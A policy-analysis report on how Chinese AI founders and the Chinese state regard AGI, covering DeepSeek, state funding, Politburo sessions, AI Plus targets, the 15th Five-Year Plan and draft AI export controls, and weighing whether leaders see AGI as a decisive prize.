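Yang would see no conflict in this. He argued that AGI and products were both goals, because user data would eventually improve models more than extra computing power could. He may be right, but the argument also conveniently lets him count every product as progress towards AGI.

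Releasing a model openly is weak evidence that a founder is sincere about building AGI. In 2024 Yang said that it would be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to give it away, and that companies that had fallen behind were the ones likely to do so. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, a record, and reports that the company is preparing to list in Hong Kong. Training a model that large is better evidence of ambition than releasing it, which by Yang's reasoning suggests that Moonshot is trying to win users from stronger rivals.

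Alibaba has spent the most. In 2025 it committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to AI infrastructure, more than its total capital spending of the previous decade. That averages about $17 billion a year, compared with the $78 billion Amazon spent in 2024. In May 2026 Alibaba reported its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of its AI spending, and Wu said it would probably spend "far, far" more than planned, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026).

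A cloud company can rent out its data centres whether or not AGI ever arrives, so this money doesn't show what Wu believes. The best evidence comes from Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, who said at the January summit that serving customers took the vast majority of his team's computing power, while American laboratories put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. In practice, AGI at Alibaba has mostly meant cloud computing. Alibaba tells shareholders in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) that the world is at "a critical inflection point" for AGI, then immediately discusses AI agents and the tokens they use, which Alibaba sells.

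Of these companies, DeepSeek has the strongest claim to an AGI mission. Moonshot and MiniMax have plausible claims, but these are hard to separate from their businesses.

### The AGI wiki

Outside the companies, "AGI" became a fashionable label. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines "Way to AGI", a Chinese site started by volunteers in April 2023. The site has drawn over two million visitors and mostly teaches people to build chatbots and make money from them. Among its hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author.

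The site also ranks 26 "AI leaders" and gives one quotation for each. Only two of the quotations discuss AGI, but this doesn't show that Chinese AI leaders care little about it, because only seven of the 26 people are from China. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are near the top. Nobody outside the site knows how the ranking works, and Qian suspects that a few of the site's founders compile it. At least 23 of the names had also appeared on *Time* magazine's annual lists of influential people in AI.

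The editors' choice of quotations matters even more. For Liang they picked a remark about the commercial value of open source, though he had said plainly he was building AGI. The count therefore reflects the interests of a group of Chinese hobbyists who were interested in business. Qian also writes that Zhipu and DeepSeek were the only Chinese startups openly claiming an interest in AGI, which overlooks Yang's interviews and Yan's speech.

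### Where the aim came from

The founders mostly cite research results and OpenAI as their influences. Liang's first shock was AlexNet, a program that in 2012 recognised images far better than its rivals and revived research on neural networks. In 2020, GPT-3 convinced him that progress would take a lot of computing power. DeepSeek started hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. Yan was a doctoral student in deep learning around the time of AlexNet. He says AlphaGo brought AI to the public's attention, but doesn't give it as his reason for founding a company.

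Yang's account is the most detailed. He decided in 2017 that language models were an important problem, and later that they were the only important one. As an intern at Google from late 2018, he learned to favour general methods that keep improving as computing power grows, rather than clever tricks for particular tasks. Google had the idea, he said, but never organised a large effort around it. OpenAI did, while people in his circle thought it was either crazy or a scam. He was already looking for a team when ChatGPT's release made the money and people available. One night in the United States, he calculated that he needed to raise at least $100 million within a few months.

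Founders did not need American training. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, where by 2008 he was convinced that AI would change the world, and he said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from overseas. The founders also drew on earlier Chinese research. Tang led the Wu Dao project at the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Yang contributed to it. In 2019 Tang stopped his laboratory's successful work on other kinds of AI and moved everyone to large models. Zhu Songchun, who runs the capital's general AI institute, rejects the American approach altogether. Interviewed by Yuan (2025) in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he urges China to try several routes, such as modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data.

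None of the founders credited the safety community's writing in these interviews and speeches. This may mean little, because interviewers mostly asked about chips, hiring and money. But one interviewer asked Yang two questions that gave him a chance to bring up safety. The first was about Anthropic's work on explaining what happens inside its models, which the company does largely for safety. Yang treated it as a matter of customers' trust and said that a model that never made things up would not need explaining. The second was whether he had considered AGI's ultimate impact on society. He talked about productivity, changing values and how people would spend their time, and did not mention catastrophe.

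Yang came closer to the subject at the 2026 summit, where he quoted an exchange with his own chatbot. He said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. He evidently knew some people were afraid, but mentioned their fear only to dismiss it. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor any stakes for humanity.

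The clearest trace of safety ideas is Tang's use of the word "superalignment", which OpenAI popularised in 2023 as a name for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Tang had already been working on large models for years, so it cannot be what drew him to them. The safety community's writing reached some Chinese readers. "Way to AGI" recommends 129 foreign sources, including many investors and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the community's founding figures. If the community influenced the Chinese founders, it was probably through OpenAI, whose founding it may also have influenced.

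### Did founders take the idea to the state?

The startup founders came too late to have introduced officials to general AI. Beijing's city government was funding general AI research by 2021, and Zhu asked for a national AGI programme in March 2023, the month Yang founded Moonshot. High-Flyer announced its plans only 17 days before the Politburo mentioned general AI on 28 April, and Liang did not give an interview about them until later.

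Founders later gained access to state institutions. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, helped chair the launch of a Bank of China programme to finance AI in January 2025. That month, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of his annual work report. The final version promoted applications of large models but not AGI.

Yan had a similar invitation on 19 January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. Li was collecting opinions on drafts of the 2026 work report and the new five-year plan. The other speakers included the head of the state electricity grid, a choreographer and a badminton player. The official account of the meeting does not include what Yan said, and Li's published remarks do not mention AI. The final five-year plan has a clause on general AI, but the final work report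 does not. Even if Yan argued for AGI at the meeting, the drafters may well have written the clause before he spoke.

There is little sign that founders have since persuaded the state to pay for AGI. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang tells investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". The national AI fund did invest a billion yuan in DeepSeek's June round, but that was 2 per cent of the total, and the fund bought shares like any other investor.

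Scientists are more likely than the founders to have drawn the state's attention to AGI. Zhu sat in the advisory assembly, and Tan Tieniu had told legislators about general AI five years before DeepSeek was founded. The state may even have influenced Tang and Yang, since both had worked on the state-backed Wu Dao project.

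## The state's response to DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials reacted to AlphaGo and ChatGPT, both foreign products, by asking how China could catch up. In January 2025 they were reacting to a domestic success by DeepSeek, a company of about 200 people that no ministry had singled out.

### What DeepSeek released

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that scored about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering. In mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind.

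DeepSeek published both models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone could download, run and adapt the models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that openness can mean many things in AI. DeepSeek did not release its training data, for instance, so outsiders could use the models but not rebuild them from scratch.

The low cost attracted as much attention as the test scores. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only V3's official training run. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. High-Flyer had earlier spent about thirty times the stated cost of the run on computers, some of it for trading.

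The saving was real but smaller than many headlines implied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that January that a comparable model from his company had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. Investors still panicked, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then.

### What officials knew about DeepSeek beforehand

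There is little public sign of official interest in DeepSeek before the end of 2024. It was not in the science ministry's "national team" of AI companies, and it had no state shareholders. Singer and Sheehan describe the DeepSeek of 2024 as "a small, unknown startup". Financial regulators had noticed High-Flyer, but they were putting pressure on its trading business.

The state helped DeepSeek indirectly. It paid for the universities that trained most of the company's researchers, and its plans had made AI a respectable career. Any Chinese AI company could have used the same advantages, so they don't mean that officials had chosen DeepSeek for support.

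Some officials noticed DeepSeek slightly before the rest of the world. Premier Li Qiang consulted Liang Wenfeng about the draft work report on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out and a week before Liang became famous. Someone must have invited Liang before R1's release, so V3 or DeepSeek's price cuts of May 2024 had probably brought him to the government's attention.

### The first two months

On 17 February Xi Jinping held a meeting with the heads of private companies, his first on that scale since 2018. Liang attended, as did the founders of Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the carmaker BYD, but he was not among the six entrepreneurs who gave speeches. Liang was invited because of DeepSeek, but Xi would have had reason to hold the meeting without it, since his main purpose was to reassure private business after years of regulatory crackdowns and weak growth.

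Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI civil servants" to handle tasks such as checking and formatting documents. Elsewhere officials used the models to help search for missing people, according to Singer and Sheehan, and doctors used them for treatment plans. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, set a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027.

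Singer and Sheehan compare this rush to the aftermath of the 2017 plan, when local officials bought AI products to show that they shared the leadership's priorities. DeepSeek's weights were free, so officials could show this cheaply even where the local government was deep in debt. Much of the adoption was superficial. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan cites a ChinAI newsletter assessment, made a few months later, that the adoption was "shallow, narrow, and slow".

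The authorities also began to guard DeepSeek. Officials in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers more generally to avoid travelling to the United States. These restrictions are stronger evidence of how much officials valued DeepSeek than Liang's invitations, because officials imposed them even though they made it harder for the company to raise money and for its staff to travel or change jobs.

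### The new state funds

Several large sources of public money for AI appeared in the same weeks, and it is tempting to attribute them to DeepSeek.

| Date in 2025 | Source of money | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan |
| 23 January | Bank of China programme for AI companies | 1 trillion yuan over five years |
| 6 March | National venture capital guidance fund, for AI and other advanced technology | Nearly 1 trillion yuan hoped for, over 20 years |

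The dates mostly rule out the idea that these investments were a response to DeepSeek. The government registered the national AI fund three days before DeepSeek released R1. The Bank of China launched its programme three days after the release, which is too soon for the bank to have planned it in response. The head of the planning ministry announced the guidance fund six weeks after that, but a fund meant to last 20 years usually takes longer than six weeks to design. It did not open until December 2025, and its trillion yuan includes money that officials hoped to attract from local governments and private investors.

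Before R1 came out, Chinese officials had already decided to put more money into AI. DeepSeek's success may have made the money easier to raise or spend, but ChatGPT and the American chip controls probably influenced the decision more.

Private investors were slower to respond. Venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Singer and Sheehan.

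### The Politburo session of April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, six and a half years after the first. Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk explains that Party officials choose the lecturer and work closely with him on the text, sometimes holding three dress rehearsals. One professor who spoke in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare. If Zheng took as long, he began in January, just as DeepSeek became famous.

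The ChinaTalk contributor also noticed that both AI sessions came a similar length of time after a foreign breakthrough. The contributor misdates AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol to November 2016, which would make the first gap 23 months, but the two gaps are close when the correct date is used.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign breakthrough | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 |
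| Politburo session | October 2018 | April 2025 |
| Gap | About 31 months | About 29 months |
| Related national policy | 2017 plan, 15 months before the session | Detailed AI Plus policy, four months after the session |

Two cases are too few to show that the Chinese leadership takes two and a half years to absorb a shock, and the sessions had different purposes. In 2018 Xi was explaining a plan that the State Council had already issued, while in 2025 he was preparing officials for one that it was still writing. The similar gaps are probably a coincidence. If DeepSeek prompted the second session, the relevant gap is three months, which is about as short as preparing a session allows.

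Xi's published remarks contained little that was new about the technology. He called for self-reliance, mastery of advanced chips and basic software, and AI research directed towards practical uses. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, found no mention of large language models, generative AI, agents or AGI. After DeepSeek made its name with a language model, the leadership responded with a lecture by Zheng, an expert on machine vision, which is an older branch of the field.

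Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in the same forum that DeepSeek's success had not led to a new strategy. Paul Triolo thought that Chinese leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, partly because they believed the United States was racing towards AGI. He read Xi's call for independent chips and software as a direct response. Triolo may be right about the leaders' mood, but Loke's view fits the text better, because Xi had been asking for independence in core technologies since 2014.

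Xi went further than before on risk. He said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted that such documents usually contain a sentence or two on safety, while this one contained a paragraph. Xi did not say which risks he meant.

Four days after the session, Xi visited an AI centre in Shanghai. AI was taking up more of his time than it had in 2023, when the Politburo mentioned general AI in one sentence during a discussion of the economy.

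### The AI Plus targets

On 26 August 2025 the State Council published its detailed policy on AI Plus. The premier had launched the initiative ten months before R1, so the idea did not come from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek made it more affordable to spread AI through the economy. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese provinces could never each have trained an advanced model, but could adapt one with free weights to local needs.

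The policy, which CSET translated as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its two numerical targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China is also meant to become an "intelligent society" by 2035.

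The smart devices include internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The policy does not define what the percentages measure. They could refer to people who own such a device, companies that use an agent, or products on sale. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could pass 70 per cent simply because people replace their old phones, but the target is extremely demanding if 70 per cent of businesses must run agents in their daily work.

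Sheehan asked several people what the figures meant, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, and got different answers. He considers the targets almost impossible to meet and thinks their vagueness shows that nobody intends to measure them. Their purpose is to give lower officials a direction. The 2017 plan's targets for the value of the AI industry were loosely defined, but statisticians could at least produce a number to compare with them.

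The planning ministry wrote the policy, according to Sheehan, and it reads like the work of economic planners, with passages on crop breeding, elder care, housekeeping and emotional companionship. One sentence calls for assessments of the risk to employment, a subject Sheehan had not seen a Chinese policy of this rank address before. The more technical passages call for very large computing clusters, better AI chips, more efficient training and research on several approaches to building models. The government also promises to support open-source AI, and even suggests that students earn course credit for contributing to it. Open source was also a principle of the 2017 plan, but by 2025 DeepSeek had shown officials that open source could make Chinese technology popular abroad.

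Sheehan doubted that AI Plus would achieve much. He argues that such policies work as a "call-and-response", in which the centre names a priority and local officials and investors supply the money. Government revenue was about a quarter of GDP in 2015, when the State Council issued Internet Plus, and he cites a projection of about 19 per cent for 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from roughly $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors no longer trusted the government to leave them alone. He also thought fitting AI into a factory was much harder than getting a restaurant to accept payments by phone.

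The second half of that argument has held up better than the first, because getting AI into factories is still slow but investors came back in 2026. That October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in one round, almost twice the total Sheehan gives for all Chinese AI companies in 2024.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The Central Committee's proposal for the plan came nine months after R1, which left time to take DeepSeek into account. The proposal called for China to carry out AI Plus in full and seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications. It also listed future industries for the state to cultivate, including robots and other embodied AI, quantum technology, nuclear fusion, hydrogen, brain-computer interfaces and 6G mobile networks.

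In another passage the drafters called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies. They listed chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, all fields where China depends on foreign suppliers or fears that it might. They did not list AI models. DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies could build good models on their own, so the drafters probably wanted to spread the use of models and reserve the extraordinary measures for fields like chips.

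By the summer of 2026, chip shortages had become more manageable. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin describes them as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories still wanted more advanced chips, and their engineers spent a lot of time adapting models to domestic chips.

The clause on exploring general AI in the final plan of March 2026 has no deadline or budget of its own. The plan confirms the approach the State Council had settled on the previous August, which made AI part of the policy for almost every sector and judged it mainly by its usefulness to those sectors.

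### Xi's statements in 2026

In a speech in January 2026, Xi called AI "epoch-making". This was stronger language than he used in his 2014 speech on robots, but it was consistent with his written instructions from about 2016. At a Politburo study session on future technologies the same month, he warned about technology escaping control.

Xi's most important public statement on AI came on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Outsiders had previously learned his views mostly from summaries of closed meetings, but here he gave the main speech before a foreign audience. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies highlights his question about how people should get along with "thinking machines". He also used the phrase "loss of control", for the first known time about AI specifically.

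Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi discussed AI's risks prominently in the speech, whereas leaders used to leave safety to the end. She connects this to the progress of Chinese companies. While their models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of advanced models as somebody else's problem. If she is right, DeepSeek and its successors raised the leadership's interest in AI's risks as well as its economic potential.

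Most of the speech and the events around it concerned China's place in the world. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and offered developing countries help with AI. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model at the same time, and Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Beijing had based a foreign policy on open release, the method DeepSeek had used. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thought Xi saw a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, since the United States had no cheap open alternative.

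### China's own export controls

Officials were meanwhile considering how much Chinese AI to share abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports.

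| Treatment in the draft | AI technologies and activities |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work |
| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data"; agents above a set performance level; designs for some advanced AI chips; voiceprint recognition |
| Automatic licence | Open-source technology; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; joint research |
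| Not covered | Use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface; technology already public |

"Core data" is a legal category for information closely tied to national security, and "important data" is the next category down. The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities that rank among the world's top ten. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) attributes these details to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

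In 2015 the State Council hoped to produce a few world-leading AI companies. By 2026 officials worried that those companies might leak technology abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who say that China used to import technology but now exports it as well, and needs to stop its core technology from leaking out. The travel limits of 2025 had the same purpose. They were meant to keep people who knew how to build the models in China, and officials later wrote rules for the models themselves.

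The controls are still weak evidence that the government considers AI uniquely valuable. The same draft covers 17 other technologies, including techniques for making solar panels and gene therapies. The ministries have revised the list many times since 2001. They had already added AI to it in August 2020, in the form of recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. At the time, President Trump was trying to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business.

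The draft's treatment of open-source models is even stronger evidence that official concern is limited. Kimi K3 is well above the draft's size threshold, but it is free to download, and the draft does not cover published technology. A company that wants to release the next such model can apply for an automatic licence. A government that thought the best model would decide the contest between the great powers would be unlikely to let companies publish it. Chinese officials seem to care more about having foreigners use Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

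Officials gave two reasons for the controls. The economic reason, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), was to protect core technologies. The other was to prevent misuse. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the commerce ministry warns of AI that writes malicious code and alters it to get past national defences. AsiaOne links this worry to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability became public in April 2026. If that link is right, an American model had again influenced Chinese policy, this time by alarming officials about what Chinese companies' models would soon be able to do.

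The ministry denied that the draft was aimed at any country, but the draft came five weeks after American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. A list of restricted exports also gives Beijing something to trade in negotiations. The exemptions are so wide that the controls would put little burden on Chinese companies, which makes them a much weaker signal than Washington's chip controls.

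Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November 2026. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October and must keep doing so until a final list takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week, according to the broadcaster.

By then the state's stake in DeepSeek had also grown. The national AI fund had bought a small stake in June. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the October round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company records published in November list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The two telecoms companies sell cloud computing and have commercial reasons to want a share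 of DeepSeek. They invested almost two years after R1, when Liang's success had already raised the price.

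## Whether China's leaders see AGI as a decisive prize

By late 2026 the Chinese state owned part of DeepSeek, limited where some AI researchers could travel and had drafted export controls on AI. A government might take these steps simply to protect an important industry, or because its leaders believed AGI would settle their rivalry with the United States. That belief would be the highest of the four levels of recognition.

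Leaders see AGI as a decisive prize if they hold three beliefs:

1. AGI is feasible soon, within years rather than decades.
2. Whoever has it first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. The state should therefore concentrate its resources on getting it first.

These are close to the ideas that Transformer found among American policymakers: "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains the argument for a lasting advantage: AI able to do AI research would help build better AI, which would do the research faster still. A country a few months ahead when this began could end up far ahead. Some analysts the paper cites reply that spies would soon wipe out any lead.

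Leaders who expect AGI soon may still think that the country in second place could copy it within months. Others may think that the first country to build AGI would dominate, but not expect that to happen until 2070. Neither group has much reason to concentrate the country's resources on one project now.

Leaders can also value AI highly without holding any of the three beliefs. When Xi called AI "epoch-making" in January 2026, he compared it to the early internet, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, points out that nobody "won" the internet and that countries competed over who could make the most of it. A government in 1900 could have subsidised power stations because it expected electricity to change everything, without believing that the first country with a national grid would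 rule the rest.

### The case that they do

Johnson (2025) argues in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that China's leaders are pursuing AGI, and he reads a series of documents as steps towards that goal. On his account, the 2017 plan made general AI a research aim, Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo made it a national priority, local governments experimented with it from 2020, and AI Plus tied it to targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

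He also argues that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI support each other. Applications earn money and help keep the Party popular, while frontier research gives China technology that foreigners can't withhold. If he is right, official talk about applications is not evidence against an AGI programme. The argument is reasonable, and Moonshot's founder says much the same about his own products.

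The documents support Johnson's view less than he suggests, because he tends to treat any mention of general or advanced AI as a mention of AGI. He counts the industry ministry's June 2025 instructions on "general large models" as evidence, though they were about upgrading factories. He also writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", but if the term need not appear, it is hard to see what speech could count against him.

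Some of the local programmes in the Jamestown Foundation article look like ordinary trade promotion. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a contest for applications of general AI, which drew over 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted another for more than 300 teams and offered some winners subsidies to set up there. Shanghai's programme of April 2025 is more relevant because it covers research fields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

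Hannas and Chang of CSET reach a similar conclusion from scientific papers. They told Kuo that China and the West were "talking the same endgame". When opinion pieces praised China for concentrating on applications, CSET replied that the country had not de-emphasised AGI. It has also found that Chinese scientists are trying more routes to AGI than American scientists are. Its *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western companies have bet billions on language models and may have little to fall back on. *Wuhan's AI Development*, also from CSET, describes a trial in the city of AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, an approach that scientists in Beijing proposed in 2021 as another way to reach AGI. There are plans to extend the trial nationwide.

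Because of this research, the number of chips China has may be a poor measure of its interest in AGI. A state that expected to reach AGI through robots or brain-inspired systems might not want the giant data centres that American laboratories build. But a science agency also funds several methods at once, with no deadline, when it doesn't know which will work. This funding fits the third level of recognition, general AI as a research aim, better than a belief that AGI is close.

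Gao Wen's writing may be better evidence of what the leaders hear, since he lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. In February 2025 he wrote in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", in ChinaTalk's translation. Gao runs a large state laboratory that would benefit if the leaders agreed with him.

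### The case that they do not

Sceptics point first to omissions in the most authoritative documents. Sheehan observes that the AI Plus policy does not cite AGI as the source of the changes it promises and contains relatively little about frontier AI of any kind. He quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat, "The next stage of generative AI isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!" In the headline of its report on the April 2025 Politburo session, Xinhua told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

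The 2026 five-year plan includes general AI only as something to explore. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reads the wording as a sign that the planners have no near date in mind for achieving it and no confidence in any one method. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* adds that the planners may not have wanted to base national strategy on a concept that experts still dispute.

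Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, recalls that at a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why Xi didn't find even a slim American lead "nearly intolerable" if he was listening to what American laboratories said about AI. The panel mostly left the question unanswered, but one possible answer is that Xi doesn't believe the laboratories.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke report in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also think it is unclear whether the top leaders would want AGI, as Americans usually define it, even if they could have it.

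One of Chan's explanations for the gap between Beijing and Washington is that Chinese technology leaders do not predict AGI as soon as American ones do. This is broadly true, with exceptions such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who said in 2024 that he expected a degree of AGI within three years.

Chan also argues that many people in China expect to catch up quickly, and this explanation probably matters more. He quotes Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. Yao told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Anyone who believes this has little reason to think that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, which must have made this belief more common.

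The sceptics also rely on a 2023 People's Daily article that explained the Politburo's call to develop general AI. Both ChinaTalk and Chan say it showed that the leaders meant general-purpose AI, not AI built for a single task. But in the passage Chan translates, the newspaper says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as people do, a description close to AGI. The article also says that such AI was still in its early stages. This supports the sceptics better, because it shows that the writer did not expect AGI soon.

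### A Chinese account of the difference

Di Dongsheng is a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials at the planning, industry and foreign ministries. In *Encircling the Cities From the Countryside* (2025), he compares the American approach to a Daoist's pursuit of immortality. Americans, he writes, expect large models to suddenly reach enlightenment and become godlike, then improve themselves and crush any less advanced rival. They fear that China will get there before them, and they hope to win by getting there first.

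Di says the Chinese are not religious enough for this. He compares their AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs in mines, ports, hospitals and workshops. He suspects that AI will keep getting closer to the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass people, without ever reaching it. He advises getting as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss, while American companies spend their money on a bubble.

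Di accurately describes the idea of a decisive prize but rejects it, so at least one person with access to the ministries knows the argument and isn't persuaded. He also thinks AI will change civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and worries that it will destroy jobs without creating new ones. He isn't an AI researcher, and some of the contrast he draws between countries is stereotype. DeepSeek doesn't fit his account easily, and he responds that Chinese companies also pursue general AI but give it away.

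### ChinaTalk's debate

In a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, a Believer and a Skeptic argued over whether people in China were "AGI-pilled". The term meant being convinced that AI would probably surpass humans at essentially everything within years, and that this justified very large investments. The definition didn't include a belief that the winner would gain a lasting advantage, so someone could be AGI-pilled without seeing AGI as a decisive prize.

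| Question | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Do policymakers believe in AGI? | The Politburo called for it in 2023, and Chinese thinkers who fear extinction must expect very powerful AI | The industry ministry funded "AGI" alongside the metaverse and planned data centres with only 1,024 chips |
| Do the laboratories? | The founders of four leading startups say so | Baidu's head says nobody knows how to build it |
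| Do investors? | The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan for AI | State banks avoid risk, and Microsoft put $14 billion into OpenAI against Alibaba's $1 billion for Moonshot |
| Is a shortage of chips the obstacle? | Companies would build giant clusters if they could get the chips | China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters |

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on policymakers, but warned that this could change. The Skeptic's argument about investors has held up least well. He said that, leaving aside DeepSeek, no major startup was worth more than $3.3 billion, but by July 2026 Moonshot was worth about ten times that. The Believer was largely right about the laboratories. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds interest in AGI well beyond DeepSeek. Zhipu's Zhang Peng, for example,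 wants to give a model "hands and feet" so that it can learn from acting in the world.

The two sides' disagreement about policymakers was mostly over how to read the same few phrases. When the Skeptic quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", the Believer called it diplomatic rhetoric. More statements like this are unlikely to settle the question.

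### Testing the two readings

A government's spending and sacrifices are harder to explain away than what its leaders say. The table compares what we would expect under each reading with what outsiders could observe by late 2026.

| Signal | If leaders see AGI as a decisive prize | If they see AI as a general-purpose technology | Observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central spending | The state pays for training frontier models | It spreads money over chips, research and applications | Broad funds, and a small stake in DeepSeek |
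| Use of chips | It pools the best chips in one project | Companies keep their chips | No public sign of pooling |
| Chip imports | It buys all the good foreign chips it can | It limits imports to help Chinese chipmakers | Officials limited imports |
| Secrecy | It isolates researchers and hides their methods | It guards trade secrets | Travel limits, and talk of harsher penalties for leaks |
| Open release | It keeps the best models closed | It promotes them abroad | Companies still publish leading models |

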